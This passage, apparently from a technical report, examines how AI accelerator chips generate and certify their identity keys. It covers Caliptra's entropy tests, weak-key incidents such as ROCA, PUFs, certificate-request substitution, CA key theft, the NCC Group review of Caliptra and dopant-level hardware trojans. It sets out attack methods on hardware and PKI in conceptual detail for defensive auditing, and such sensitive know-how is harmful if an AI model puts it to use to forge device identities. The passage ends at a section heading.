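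The adaptive proportion test looks for a value that appears too often within a window of samples. Caliptra's version counts ones, and by default it fails if a window contains more than 1,536 of them or fewer than 512. The default window size is 512, which can't mean 512 bits because the upper limit would then be larger than the window. If each sample has four bits, the window contains 2,048 bits and the test accepts anything between a quarter and three-quarters ones, so the 70 per cent source would normally pass.

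Both tests are good at finding a broken wire or a noise source that has stopped. OpenTitan adds two more, the bucket and Markov tests, which look for other patterns in the raw bits. But none of these tests can detect whether someone else could predict a varied, balanced stream of bits. The chip maker can also change Caliptra's thresholds, so a customer needs the actual settings to interpret the chip's self-test.

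### When devices made guessable keys

The best-known evidence that devices can generate bad keys unnoticed comes from *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, a 2012 paper by Nadia Heninger and colleagues. They scanned the public internet and collected about 5.8 million distinct certificates from servers using TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and 6.2 million keys from servers using SSH, a protocol for remote login.

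Many of these servers used RSA, in which a public key contains the product of two large secret primes. Nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from a well-made product. But if two devices' keys share one prime, anyone with both public keys can recover all the primes. For example, if the products are 77 and 91, a computer can find their greatest common divisor, 7, almost instantly. Dividing each product by 7 then gives the other primes, 11 and 13, which breaks both keys.

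Heninger and colleagues ran this calculation across more than 11 million RSA keys. They obtained the private keys of about 64,000 TLS servers, or 0.5 per cent of those in the scan, and of 0.03 per cent of the SSH servers. They also found that at least 5.57 per cent of TLS servers and 9.60 per cent of SSH servers appeared vulnerable because they shared whole keys with other servers. The sharing resulted from either poor randomness or default keys installed by the manufacturer.

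The weak keys came mostly from routers, firewalls and server-management cards. Many of these devices generated their keys when they first started, before the operating system had collected enough unpredictable events, so two devices could begin in the same state and choose the same first prime. A small difference, such as a clock tick, then gave them different second primes. In an extreme case, some IBM management cards chose from only nine primes, which allowed 36 different keys.

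A new accelerator also makes its root secret soon after it first receives power. It has a dedicated noise source, so it doesn't need to wait for network traffic or keystrokes, but the source has to work properly from the first moments. SP 800-90B includes restart tests for this, in which a laboratory restarts the source 1,000 times, collects 1,000 samples after each restart and compares them. A chip draws its root secret only once, so these tests are more relevant than a long recording from a generator that has been running for hours.

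### How many matches to expect in a million chips

Caliptra's elliptic-curve and ML-DSA keys have no prime factors to share, so identical public keys would be the main sign of a weak random number generator. The manufacturer can check for duplicates because it receives each chip's public key when it certifies the chip.

Suppose that a company makes n chips and that a fault leaves the generator with b bits of effective entropy, meaning that it picks evenly from 2^b possible secrets. The number of pairs of chips is n(n − 1)/2, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^b. The expected number of matching pairs is therefore:

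`n(n − 1) / 2^(b+1)`

A million chips form almost 500 billion pairs. To compare the chance of a match with the risk from guessing, we also assume that an attacker knows the obfuscation key and can test a billion secrets per second.

| Effective entropy | Expected matching pairs in a million chips | Time to try every secret |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | About 116 | 4 seconds |
| 40 bits | About 0.45 | 18 minutes |
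| 48 bits | About 0.002 | 3 days |
| 64 bits | About 0.00000003 | 585 years |
| 128 bits | Practically none | About 10^22 years |

With 32 bits of entropy, a search for duplicate secrets would certainly expose the problem. With 40 bits, the chance of finding a match is only about 37 per cent. With 48 bits, the manufacturer would almost certainly find nothing, but an attacker could still recover any chip's secret within three days. Every manufacturer should check for duplicates because it takes little effort, but finding none rules out only the worst failures.

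### A fault that left no duplicates

Sometimes the random bits are fine and the error comes in the step that turns them into a key. Matúš Nemec and colleagues (2017) found such a case, known as ROCA, and described it in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*. The chip maker Infineon supplied a software library that generated RSA keys inside smartcards and security chips. To save time, the library chose only primes with a particular form:

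`p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)`

M is the product of the first several dozen or more primes and is fixed for each key length. "Mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. Only k and a varied from key to key. In a 512-bit RSA key, each prime is 256 bits long, but this form left only about 99 bits of freedom.

The researchers could recognise an affected key from its public half alone, because the pattern in the two primes carries over to their product. They could also factor the key much faster than normal, with an estimated worst case of less than three months on one processor core for a 1,024-bit key and less than 100 years for a 2,048-bit key. The work divides easily among many cores, so a well-funded attacker could break a chosen 2,048-bit key in days. About 750,000 Estonian identity cards had the flaw, and Estonia suspended the affected certificates in November 2017.

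The private keys had never left the chips, and some of the products had passed formal security certification. The flaw also didn't produce many identical keys, so a check for duplicates would not have found it. Because Caliptra is open, anyone can check the steps between the random number and the identity key for such flaws. With a closed chip, a customer has to hope that an independent reviewer has checked them.

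### Passing statistical tests is weak evidence

Manufacturers often cite results from standard statistical test suites as evidence that a generator's output is random. For example, Microchip's *8.9.2 Embedded Characteristics* page lists one of its generators as passing NIST's SP 800-22 suite and an older suite called Diehard. These tests check for patterns such as too many ones or repeated sequences, and a failure is a good reason to reject a generator.

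Passing both collections of tests does not show that a chip's output is unpredictable. A chip could add a counter to its serial number, hash the result with SHA-256, then increase the counter and repeat. The output should pass, but anyone who knows the method and the serial number can reproduce every bit. The tests examine only the numbers, but unpredictability also depends on what an attacker knows about how the chip made them.

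Conditioning makes a weak generator harder to detect, because a good hash function hides nearly every defect in the raw noise. A generator with 32 bits of entropy can pass statistical tests of its output as easily as one with 256. A deliberately sabotaged generator could pass too, and finding one requires an audit of the design and the factory.

More useful evidence would include raw noise samples from many chips, taken at different temperatures and voltages and after many restarts. The manufacturer should also explain which physical effect produces the noise and why its min-entropy estimate is reasonable. Microchip's page also lists health tests that follow SP 800-90B. These are more relevant than passing statistical tests, but they too only detect faults.

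### Storing a random number or regenerating it from a PUF

An attacker with the right microscope may be able to read a random number stored in fuses. A physically unclonable function (PUF) instead derives the key each time the chip starts, by measuring tiny differences between supposedly identical circuits, such as which of two transistors switches first. There is normally no stored key to read while the power is off.

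CHIPS Alliance wants fuse shielding to be good enough that reading the secret ruins the chip. It reasons that an attacker who has destroyed the chip would usually have to get a counterfeit into the supply chain to use its secret. This is less reassuring for rented accelerators. A dishonest data-centre operator could destroy one of its own chips to read the secret, then use it to impersonate the chip from an ordinary computer. Remote customers see only network messages, so they would not know that the chip had been destroyed.

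The main problem with PUFs is that their measurements are noisy. Heat and voltage change some bits from one startup to the next, and the circuits also age. A key with even one wrong bit is useless, so the chip needs error correction, which usually depends on stored helper data.

In a simple scheme, the chip uses five PUF cells for each bit of the key. When it first sets up the key, it stores the differences between the cells and the key bit. At each later start, it applies these differences to a new measurement and takes a majority vote. If each cell has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the vote fails for about 0.9 per cent of key bits, so a 256-bit key would be correct at only about one start in nine. With fifteen cells per bit, or 3,840 in total, about one start in a hundred would still fail, so real designs need better codes or more stable cells.

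Helper data isn't supposed to reveal the key, but it can make key bits easier to guess if the cells aren't perfectly balanced. If 70 per cent of cells tended towards one, the helper data would show that all the cells had the same value in about a sixth of the five-cell groups. An attacker who assumed that they were all ones would guess that key bit correctly almost 99 per cent of the time. A PUF therefore needs an entropy assessment, just as a random number generator does.

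Some chips may also have to load PUF data from outside. CHIPS Alliance allows this data to come from flash memory or the server's maintenance controller in Caliptra 2.0, but said in the specification that it was still analysing the effect on security.

### A key that nobody ever knows

Bellemare argues that PUFs are the best candidate for what he calls oblivious generation, in which no party knows the root secret before, during or after its creation. An internal random number generator meets this condition when it creates the secret, but the chip must then store the secret in fuses or similar memory, where someone could later photograph it. A PUF derives the secret from physical variations that the manufacturer can neither predict nor control, and it needs no permanent copy. Ideally, probing the PUF also changes its physical properties and destroys the secret.

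Bellemare is careful to call this a research direction. He cites attacks that probed a PUF and extracted its response without altering it, and others that targeted the error correction. One design tried to solve the noise problem by applying a high voltage to pairs of transistors until one of each pair broke down permanently. This made the output stable, but the permanent physical difference also made the PUF more like a fuse. Other researchers used an electron microscope to see which transistors had broken and reconstructed the key with very high accuracy.

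He also concedes that a PUF doesn't prove that the manufacturer built the chip as designed. A dishonest manufacturer could add a circuit that reads the PUF's output and leaks it. A PUF could help with that problem only if it depended on the whole chip, so that any alteration would change the key.

Bellemare assumes an attacker with unlimited skill and equipment, against whom the fuses are a serious weakness. For an accelerator, CHIPS Alliance's preferred arrangement seems better than relying on a PUF alone. It keeps the random number in shielded fuses and uses a PUF to supply the obfuscation key, so a thief has to defeat both. The drawback is that if heat and age push the PUF beyond what its error correction can repair, the chip permanently loses its identity, and the manufacturer has no copy from which to restore it.

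## Certifying the chip's public key

A chip that has generated its own private key can produce signatures that nobody else can, but those signatures don't show that they came from an accelerator. Anyone can generate a key pair on a laptop and claim that the public key belongs to an accelerator. A remote model owner therefore needs a statement from someone who knows which public key came from which chip.

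Normally only the manufacturer knows which public key belongs to which chip, because it had the chip on its test equipment when the key first appeared. Its provisioning CA signs the public key, and customers accept what the CA signs. On-chip generation stops the manufacturer from copying the chip's private key, but a dishonest manufacturer could generate a different key pair, certify it under the same serial number and use it instead. As Richardson points out, anyone with the CA's private key can impersonate any specific device this way. A customer who checks only that the certificate chain ends at the manufacturer wouldn't notice the change unless they had also recorded the chip's original public key. A government that can't make the manufacturer hand over a chip's private key could still make it sign a false certificate.

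### From the chip to the certificate

In Caliptra, the open root-of-trust design, certification takes place while the chip is still in its manufacturing state. CHIPS Alliance describes the following procedure:

1. The test equipment writes the certificate's attributes into fuses, including the manufacturer's serial number for the chip.
2. Once the chip has its root secret, the equipment sets a bit through the debug port to ask for a certificate signing request.
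3. The boot code derives the device identity key, puts the public half and the attributes into a request, and signs the request with the private half. It makes one request for the elliptic-curve key and another for the quantum-resistant ML-DSA key.
4. The boot code adds an HMAC tag and leaves everything in a block of memory that the test equipment can read.
5. The test equipment reads the block and forwards it to the HSM that holds the CA's key, over an isolated manufacturing network.
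6. The HSM checks the tag and signs a certificate for each public key.
7. The manufacturer stores the results, either in memory elsewhere on the chip or in a service that the chip's users can reach.

The chip needs to store only the CA's signatures, not whole certificates, because it can rebuild the certificates at startup by recalculating its public keys and reading the attributes from its fuses. According to CHIPS Alliance, the signatures take up 96 bytes for the elliptic-curve key and 4,627 bytes for the ML-DSA key.

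The manufacturer's serial number links each chip to its production records. Each certificate has a separate serial number, which is 20 bytes of a hash of the public key with small adjustments. If a clerical error pairs a certificate's serial number with the wrong key, the mismatch can reveal it. This check doesn't stop an attacker, who can calculate the correct serial number for his own key.

The test equipment writes the manufacturer's serial number into the chip's fuses, and the chip copies whatever number is there into its certificate request. A swap when the equipment writes the number therefore produces a valid certificate with the wrong serial number. CHIPS Alliance sets the certificate to expire at the end of the year 9999, so in practice a wrong certificate stays valid until somebody revokes it.

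### What the signature on a request proves

The CA checks the signature on a request using the public key in that request. A valid signature shows that whoever made the request held the matching private key. The check stops people from obtaining certificates for public keys that aren't theirs, and it catches transmission errors.

The signature doesn't show where the private key is. A laptop running free software can produce a request with the same format and attributes and a valid signature. The signature would also be valid if a factory database held a second copy of the private key, or if a weak random number generator had made the key easy to guess. The CA doesn't send the chip a random number to include, so it can't tell when the requester signed. Unless something else authenticates the request, the CA is trusting the test equipment to report correctly that it came from a chip.

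### Substituting a request

Suppose an intruder controls the computer that runs the tester. When chip 5,001 produces its certificate request, the intruder holds it back. He generates a key pair in software, copies the chip's attributes into a new request, signs it with his own private key and sends it to the HSM. The signature is valid and the CA is expecting that serial number, so it issues a certificate that identifies a key on the intruder's computer as belonging to accelerator 5,001.

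He can use that key to certify an attestation key of his own, write a report listing the approved firmware, and ask a model owner for the model key. He doesn't need any chip's secret to do this, so it works no matter how well the chips generated theirs.

A simple swap leaves evidence, because no certificate covers the real chip's identity key and the chip's first attestation therefore fails. A manufacturer would catch the swap if it asked every finished chip for an attestation, using equipment the intruder doesn't control. The intruder could avoid this by swapping requests only for chips he expects to fail a later test, since the manufacturer will probably scrap them before anyone tries to use them.

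He could also submit the chip's real request along with his own. The HSM can block this by accepting a repeated serial number only if the public key is the same, and it should alert somebody if the key is different. Legitimate retests will still pass, because a chip's root secret doesn't change and so always produces the same public key.

Because Caliptra 1.0 alone doesn't stop a substituted request, CHIPS Alliance tells vendors to check whether any component between the chip and the HSM could alter or forge the chip's request. If outside equipment supplies the root secret, they should also check whether it could write the same value into several chips. Chips that shared both that value and an obfuscation key would have the same identity key, and the CA would receive the same public key under several serial numbers.

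### How Caliptra 2.0 authenticates the request

For version 2.0, CHIPS Alliance states that Caliptra protects the integrity of certificate requests. CHIPS Alliance gives the method in the ROM specification. The boot code puts both requests into one envelope and calculates a 64-byte tag over it. In simplified form:

`tag = HMAC(V, envelope)`

V is a secret that the vendor makes available to the boot code. The HSM recomputes the tag and signs only if the result matches the tag it received. An attacker who controls the tester but doesn't know V can't make a valid tag for their own request. They also can't replace just one of the two requests, because the tag covers both. CHIPS Alliance lists a key for this purpose among the hardware additions that preceded version 2.1.

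HMAC is symmetric, so the HSM must also have V or be able to derive it. This brings back a small part of the problem with injection, because a secret now exists both inside and outside the chip. How serious that is depends on whether V is the same in every chip.

If all chips of one design share V, anyone who extracts it from a single chip can authenticate any number of false requests. A dishonest test house could extract it from the many rejected chips it handles. Like a shared obfuscation key, V could then become worthless while the chip is still in production. If each chip has its own V, the manufacturer must keep a list of the values or a master key for deriving them. A thief who copied either would still have to intercept a particular chip's request before the CA certified that chip.

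In both cases, V is much less valuable to a thief than a root secret, because V becomes useless when the manufacturer stops certifying the design, while a stolen root secret works for the life of the chip. A buyer should still ask who holds V and how many chips share it.

Some security chips come with another way to authenticate a new key. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026), which covers the company's switch trays, lists an endorsement key in each Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM's manufacturer certifies this key, which can only decrypt. In the Trusted Computing Group's standard procedure, a CA encrypts a challenge to the endorsement key, and the TPM reveals the answer only if it also holds the key the CA has been asked to certify. A request from a laptop would fail this test. However, the CA relies on the TPM manufacturer to certify the endorsement key correctly, so an attacker might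 try the same substitution at the manufacturer's factory instead.

### Theft and misuse of the CA's signing key

Authenticating requests does not help if the attacker can sign certificates himself. Richardson separates disclosure of a CA's private key from cases where the key stays secret but the CA signs something it shouldn't. His example of wrongful signing is Comodo, a CA for websites, which issued certificates in 2011 to an intruder who had broken into the account of a reseller that Comodo trusted to approve requests. The reseller's role was rather like that of a test house. Comodo could revoke the certificates and keep operating because its signing key had not leaked.

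| What the attacker controls | False devices he can create | What the manufacturer's records show | Effect on genuine chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link between the chip and the HSM | One for each false request the HSM accepts | An ordinary certificate for each | A chip whose request he replaced fails attestation |
| An account that can order signatures | Any number the HSM allows, while his access lasts | Each signature, unless he can alter the HSM's log | None |
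| A copy of the CA's private key | Any number, anywhere, until customers reject the CA | Nothing | None at first, but customers may later reject them along with the CA |

A thief with the CA's private key can issue certificates without touching a chip or returning to the factory. He can also choose the date on each certificate, so customers can't protect themselves by accepting only certificates dated before the theft. If the CA signs its own revocation lists, he can also revoke the certificates of genuine chips.

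The provisioning scheme in OpenTitan's documents, which the open hardware project Open Secura also hosts, does not rely on the foundry or the test house to keep certificate-signing keys secret. A manufacturer taking the same approach can put the key in a hardware security module (HSM) at the factory, where staff can use the key but not read it, or keep the HSM somewhere else. An HSM makes the key hard to copy, but an intruder with a valid account can still use it to sign certificates.

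Richardson describes a third failure, in which the manufacturer loses the key without anyone stealing it. Existing certificates remain trustworthy, but the CA can't issue new ones. If customers expect regular revocation statements signed with the same key, every chip under that CA will eventually fail their checks.

### NVIDIA's five certificates

Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM Research and Ohio State University and published their analysis at the MLSys conference in 2026, extracted the H100's certificate chain by intercepting functions in NVIDIA's driver and attestation software. Each certificate in the chain vouches for the key that signs the one above it in this table:

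| Certificate | Key it vouches for | Where the checker gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs attestation reports | The GPU |
| Device identity | The private key in the GPU's fuses | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The CA that certifies individual GPUs | NVIDIA's driver |
| Model | A CA between the provisioner and the root, presumably for one GPU model | NVIDIA's driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's root CA, which signs its own certificate | The driver, but the checker substitutes its own copy |

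The substitution in the last row is necessary because an attacker who had tampered with the driver could otherwise supply their own root certificate and create the other four certificates under it.

NVIDIA's factory is involved only up to the device identity certificate. The GPU makes the attestation key itself, by mixing a secret in its fuses with measurements of its firmware:

`(a, A) = KeyGen(Mix(s, m))`

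Here s is the fused secret, m is the set of firmware measurements, a is the private attestation key and A is the public one. "Mix" stands for a calculation inside NVIDIA's closed firmware. The GPU then signs a certificate for A with its device identity key, in effect acting as a CA for its own attestation key. If a firmware update changes m, the attestation key changes too, and the GPU can certify the new one without contacting NVIDIA.

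A remote checker can't repeat this calculation because it doesn't have s. It can confirm only that the device identity key signed a certificate for A, and has to rely on a genuine GPU signing only keys derived this way. An attacker with a false device identity certificate could skip the mixing step, sign any attestation key he chose and fill in measurements that the checker would accept.

### One CA for each factory

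NVIDIA's documents on other products describe its CA hierarchy in more detail. In the chain for its switch trays, a common root certifies an intermediate CA at NVIDIA's headquarters, which certifies the provisioning CA at each factory.

NVIDIA's network cards have a longer certificate chain. According to *ConnectX7 Certificates*, the top three certificates come with the card's firmware image. The factory writes the fourth into write-protected memory, and the card generates three more, with hashes of its firmware, each time it starts. *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes a similar arrangement for a later card. These documents cover switches and network cards, so they don't show how many provisioning CAs NVIDIA runs for its GPUs.

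Separate CAs limit the damage from a stolen key. Suppose a company makes a million chips, split equally among four factories. If one CA certifies them all, the theft of its key puts every chip under suspicion. With a CA at each factory, the number of suspect chips falls to 250,000. If each factory also switches to a new CA key after every 50,000 chips, it falls to 50,000. Richardson suggests asking manufacturers how many devices each subordinate CA certifies before they retire it, and how long they use it. A manufacturer should destroy each retired key, since a thief can use an old one just as well as a current one.

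To replace or investigate a CA, the manufacturer needs to know which chips that CA certified. The fuse map in the CHIPS Alliance provisioning guide includes a 16-byte field identifying the manufacturing HSM, which would help if the production records were lost or suspect.

### Offline roots and split keys

If the root key is kept offline, a break-in at a factory exposes at most one subordinate CA, and the root can certify a replacement. An offline root does not protect the online CA that signs for individual chips. Richardson warns that slow access to the root key tempts technical staff to build workarounds. Some organisations use the root to sign all the subordinates they expect to need, then destroy the root's private key.

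The danger with a well-guarded key is that the manufacturer might lose access to it. Secret sharing reduces this risk without giving any one person the whole key. Suppose that the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The manufacturer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws this line:

`y = 7 + 3x`

The three people each receive one point on the line, at (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can redraw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person alone has only one point, and a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime, and use curves instead of lines when more than two people have to take part.

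In general, k of the n shareholders must cooperate. Adi Shamir, who invented the scheme, suggested n = 2k − 1, so that a simple majority can recover the key. Richardson advises companies to keep both numbers confidential, because they reveal how many people a criminal would have to coerce. He thinks a company can safely publish the difference, n − k, which is the number of shares it can lose and still recover the key. A smaller k lets a company place enough shareholders on each of two continents to keep working if travel stops, but it also means a criminal needs to coerce fewer people.

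Splitting a key protects it in storage and makes recovery possible, but it can't control everyday certification because three executives can't meet for each of 100,000 chips. It would be more practical for several people to approve a quota, such as 10,000 signatures for the next batch, after which the HSM would stop signing. If an intruder with access to the HSM signed anything, those signatures would count against the quota, and the production line would run short of signatures for real chips.

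### Counting certificates against chips

A manufacturer can also look for false certificates by comparing the number of valid certificates with the number of chips it shipped. Suppose that 100,000 chips receive certificates and 3,000 of them fail a later test. The manufacturer should revoke the certificates of those 3,000. If it instead compared all the certificates it issued with the chips that entered production, both totals would be 100,000, even if an intruder had replaced the certificate requests of some rejected chips. Holding back each certificate until the chip has passed every test would avoid most of this work.

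The totals have to match exactly. A factory that ignored differences of 0.1 per cent could miss up to 100 false devices in this lot, and a thief needs only one to request a model key. Matching individual serial numbers is better, because a missing certificate and an extra one cancel out in a total.

Neither kind of matching can detect a stolen CA key, since the thief makes his certificates elsewhere and they never enter the manufacturer's records.

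### Publishing what the CA signs

Websites' CAs faced a similar problem, and browsers such as Chrome now require new website certificates to appear in public logs. Anyone can read a log, and its operator can add to it but can't secretly rewrite it. The operator hashes every certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, and signs it. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a million, the operator supplies about 20 intermediate hashes, or 640 bytes. A checker combines them with the certificate's hash and compares the result with the signed one.

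An accelerator manufacturer could also publish every device certificate in a public log, and model owners could refuse any device whose certificate wasn't there. A thief with a stolen CA key would then have to publish each false certificate before using it, and the manufacturer could spot certificates that its HSMs never signed. Customers could also check on the manufacturer by looking for a second public key under the serial number of a chip they own. Independent observers would need to compare copies of the log, in case the operator showed different versions to different people.

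A log is much weaker against a substituted request. The CA did sign that certificate, so it looks like any other entry until somebody compares it with the physical chip.

The commercial objection is that a log would reveal to competitors how many accelerators a company makes. Listing only hashes of the certificates would hide the serial numbers but not the total. Dummy entries would hide the total, but would also stop outsiders from comparing it with the number of chips sold.

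NVIDIA's documentation for network devices describes a public web service that provides the certificates used for attestation. To work as a log, the service would also have to provide proof that its operator hadn't removed entries or given different answers to different customers.

### A second signature from the buyer

A buyer can reduce its dependence on the manufacturer's CA by having its own CA also sign the chip's public key. CHIPS Alliance allows an owner's CA to endorse several of Caliptra's public keys, including the device identity key, but leaves the procedure to the owner. NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-9 network cards keep the manufacturer's certificate chain in one slot and have other slots for customers' chains.

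Unlike a remote CA, the buyer has the chip in its hands. It can connect the chip directly to a trusted computer, send it a random number, check the reply against the chip's public key and then sign that key. If the buyer's key broker requires both the manufacturer's signature and the buyer's, a thief who has stolen the manufacturer's CA key still can't pass off a laptop as one of the buyer's accelerators. The buyer can sign an owner identity key instead, which also protects against someone who learned the root secret before delivery.

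This works well for a company that runs its own models on its own accelerators. It helps a renter much less, because the buyer is the data-centre operator, and an operator that wanted the renter's weights could sign a software key. The second signature would help the renter only if it came from someone who was independent of both the manufacturer and the operator and had tested the chip in person.

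## Auditing the design and the factory

An auditor has to work out where a key came from using evidence from the design, the silicon, the test modes, the factory and the CA's records. Testing the finished chip can't show this, because a chip with an injected key signs messages in the same way as one that generated its own.

The claim is that each chip generates its own key and that the key never leaves the chip. An auditor can watch some chips generate their keys. Watching can't confirm that a key stays in a chip over several months, so for that part the auditor has to look for every route out and check that each one is closed.

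### Reading the design

The auditor starts with the hardware source and the ROM code. For Caliptra, the auditor traces the 512 random bits from the generator to the fuses and lists every circuit and program that could read them on the way. The auditor should also check whether the code erases its working copy even when a fuse write fails, and which settings a test machine can change before generation starts.

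A source review can find a way for the secret to leave a correctly built chip, but it can't show that the foundry built the chip to that design. It also can't cover parts whose designs the reviewer doesn't have. In a Caliptra chip, these may include the noise source and fuses, because each chip maker supplies its own designs for them and may keep those closed.

### The NCC Group review of Caliptra

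Two consultants from the security company NCC Group reviewed Caliptra for Microsoft in August and September 2023, over 30 person-days of work (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023, *Caliptra Security Assessment*). They examined the ROM code, the first changeable firmware and the firmware that runs after it. Microsoft asked them, among other things, whether signing could leak information about the root secret, whether the code erased cryptographic material after use, and whether a chip in debug mode could still present certificates leading back to the vendor.

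The consultants reported 26 findings: two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. One high-risk flaw was in the ROM code, which verified firmware using a hashing circuit that the rest of the chip could also use, and didn't lock that circuit properly. A malicious component elsewhere on the chip could have made Caliptra verify a clean firmware image and then run a different one. The other was in the code that lets other parts of the chip use keys derived from Caliptra's secrets. One request could change the keys used for another, so the chip might certify a public key and then sign with a private key that didn't match it.

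The informational findings also matter for key generation. One concerned the driver that supplies random numbers, which arrive from the hardware in blocks of four words. If a program had asked for a number of words not divisible by four, the driver could have returned values before the generator was ready, and those values might not have been random. No program did this at the time, so NCC Group gave the flaw its lowest rating. A later program that made such a request could have made the flaw serious, even if the driver had not changed.

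Caliptra's developers responded quickly. NCC Group retested the code in October, found one more weakness, and wrote in its summary that the developers had correctly fixed every finding by 13 October. Its table of findings, however, lists 25 as fixed and one as "Risk Accepted". The developers kept the behaviour described in that finding and documented it, which seems reasonable, but someone who read only the summary would think they had changed it.

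Seven of the findings were in the ROM, which nobody can update after the chip is made. An auditor who relies on the fixes therefore has to determine which ROM version the chip contains.

Hardware was outside the review's formal scope, though the consultants referred to the hardware source when they needed to and briefly checked the elliptic-curve circuit. They didn't examine a factory or any silicon. Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors except in blocks marked as unsafe. It had hundreds of these blocks, too many to review in the time available, so the consultants concentrated on those that an attacker could reach from outside.

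The 2023 review's date matters most for the claim about on-chip generation, because Caliptra's built-in procedure for making a root secret arrived later, with version 2.0. The review covered an older version, which took its secret from outside, so it does not support a vendor's claim of on-chip generation.

### What outsiders could not learn about the H100

Because the H100's firmware is closed, Gu and colleagues could study it only from the outside, and they could not determine which of the chip's internal processors performs attestation. According to a 2023 talk at GTC, NVIDIA's conference, it is the Foundation Security Processor, but according to NVIDIA's patents, it is SEC2. Gu and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is fair for a customer who already trusts the whole GPU, but an auditor of key custody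 needs to know exactly which processors can read the identity key and what firmware they run.

The order in which the processors start each other was also unclear, because the hand-off happens inside the chip. The researchers then tried to read the GPU's control registers as a hostile data-centre operator would, making about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode on, 99.78 per cent of them returned zero and 1,042 returned some other value. A zero could mean that the chip was hiding a register or that there was nothing at that address. NVIDIA has published no guide to these registers, and Gu and colleagues asked it to explain what the exposed ones do and why they need to be accessible.

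None of these experiments could have shown where the identity key came from, because they began with a finished GPU. NVIDIA could show an auditor its source code and factory records under a confidentiality agreement, and that audit might be as thorough as any review of Caliptra. But customers would have to trust the auditor's judgement, whereas anyone who doubts NCC Group's review of Caliptra can read the same code.

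### Whether the silicon matches the source

The ROM is the easiest part to compare. The auditor can compile the source and check that the result is identical to the file the chip maker sent to the foundry. Confirming what the foundry put in the chip is harder. In the version NCC Group reviewed, the ROM code hashed itself at startup and stopped if the result was wrong, but it then discarded the hash, which never reached an attestation report. This test catches manufacturing faults, but a foundry that altered the ROM on purpose could also alter the test.

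A laboratory can check a chip for hardware trojans, which are malicious changes to its circuits, by stripping the chip layer by layer, photographing each layer and comparing the photographs with the layout. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) designed a trojan that this inspection would normally miss.

A foundry adds impurities called dopants to silicon to control how each transistor conducts. Changing the dopants in a few chosen transistors can fix a gate's output permanently at one. The wiring and the outlines of the transistors stay the same, and these are usually all that photographs of the chip show reliably.

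They applied the idea to the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. In simplified form, its last stage works like this:

`output = AES(k, c)`

Both k and c are 128-bit numbers that the generator keeps refreshing with new randomness. The trojan replaces k and all but n bits of c with constants. Someone who knows the constants then has only 2^n possibilities to try. With n set to 32, the output still passed the NIST suite of statistical tests.

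The altered circuit could also pass the generator's built-in self-test, which feeds a fixed input through the circuit and compares a checksum of the result with a stored value. Becker and colleagues concluded that such tests are good at finding defects but not trojans.

If every chip in a run of a million had the 32-bit version, the manufacturer's search for duplicate public keys should expose it. If the foundry altered only 1,000 of them, the expected number of matching pairs would be about 0.0001. Checking for duplicates can therefore help detect sabotage of a whole production run but is unlikely to catch a small number of altered chips.

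The researchers' second trojan changed the power consumption of just two gates in an encryption circuit. The circuit still calculated correctly, but someone who knew about the change could work out the key by measuring the power. A chip with a trojan like this could generate a random secret and still leak it to anyone nearby with the right equipment.

In 2013 Becker and colleagues said that nobody had found a real hardware trojan and that every example came from academic research. They thought the main practical obstacles for an attacker were probably understanding the target's design and learning how its maker tests it. Publishing a design removes some of that difficulty, although a foundry already has the layout.

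Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, showed that a laboratory can detect dopant changes by imaging the contact layer, where the wiring meets the transistors. This layer takes up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. An auditor who receives a clean imaging report should therefore ask whether the laboratory imaged the contact layer and, if so, over how much of the chip.

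Bellemare notes that newer X-ray methods might map all of a chip's metal layers without destroying it, though the research is at an early stage. Such a scan would miss a dopant change, which doesn't alter the metal. He also mentions logic encryption, in which the designer adds a lock to the circuit and loads the key after manufacture, so the foundry can't fully understand what it is building. Researchers have found ways to steal that key as it moves from memory to the lock.

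### How many chips to open

A change to the manufacturing masks would affect every chip made with them, so opening one chip would be enough if the inspection were thorough. A careful saboteur would alter only some chips. To have confidence C of finding at least one altered chip, an auditor needs a random sample of size:

`n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)`

Here p is the fraction of chips that someone has altered. The formula follows from the chance that n chips are all clean, which is (1 − p)^n in a large batch. For 95 per cent confidence, the auditor must open 299 chips if 1 per cent are altered and 2,995 if 0.1 per cent are.

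These numbers assume that the laboratory detects every alteration. If it misses half of them, the auditor needs 598 chips instead of 299. Finding no altered chips in the sample also doesn't prove that the lot has none. If 500 chips in a lot of 100,000 were altered, a sample of 299 would still contain no altered chips about 22 per cent of the time.

Sampling does little to protect a buyer whom an attacker has singled out. A thief who wants one company's model weights may need only one altered chip in that company's delivery. Opening 2,995 chips from a lot of 100,000 gives about a 3 per cent chance of finding a single altered one. A dishonest supplier could also add the altered chip to the order after the inspector has left.

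A buyer does better by choosing the sample from its own delivery. Opening any one chip exposes the fraud if the supplier altered all 64 in an order. But if the supplier altered only one, the buyer would have to destroy 61 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, and would have only three left to use.

The chips that the laboratory opens are not the ones that go into service, so its findings apply to the rest only if the sample was random and nobody swapped the remaining chips afterwards. Bellemare therefore says that destructive inspection must be combined with a "cut-and-choose" protocol, in which the supplier commits to a batch before it knows which chips the inspector will pick.

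For accelerators, the supplier could commit by publishing the public key of every chip in a batch of 100. The inspector then picks 50 at random and opens them, and the buyer accepts the other 50 only if their keys are on the list. A supplier that altered ten chips would escape detection about once in 1,700 attempts, but one that altered a single chip would escape half the time.

Even perfect imaging shows only what the foundry built, not whether a test machine kept a copy of a number it wrote into the fuses.

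### Test modes and how they close

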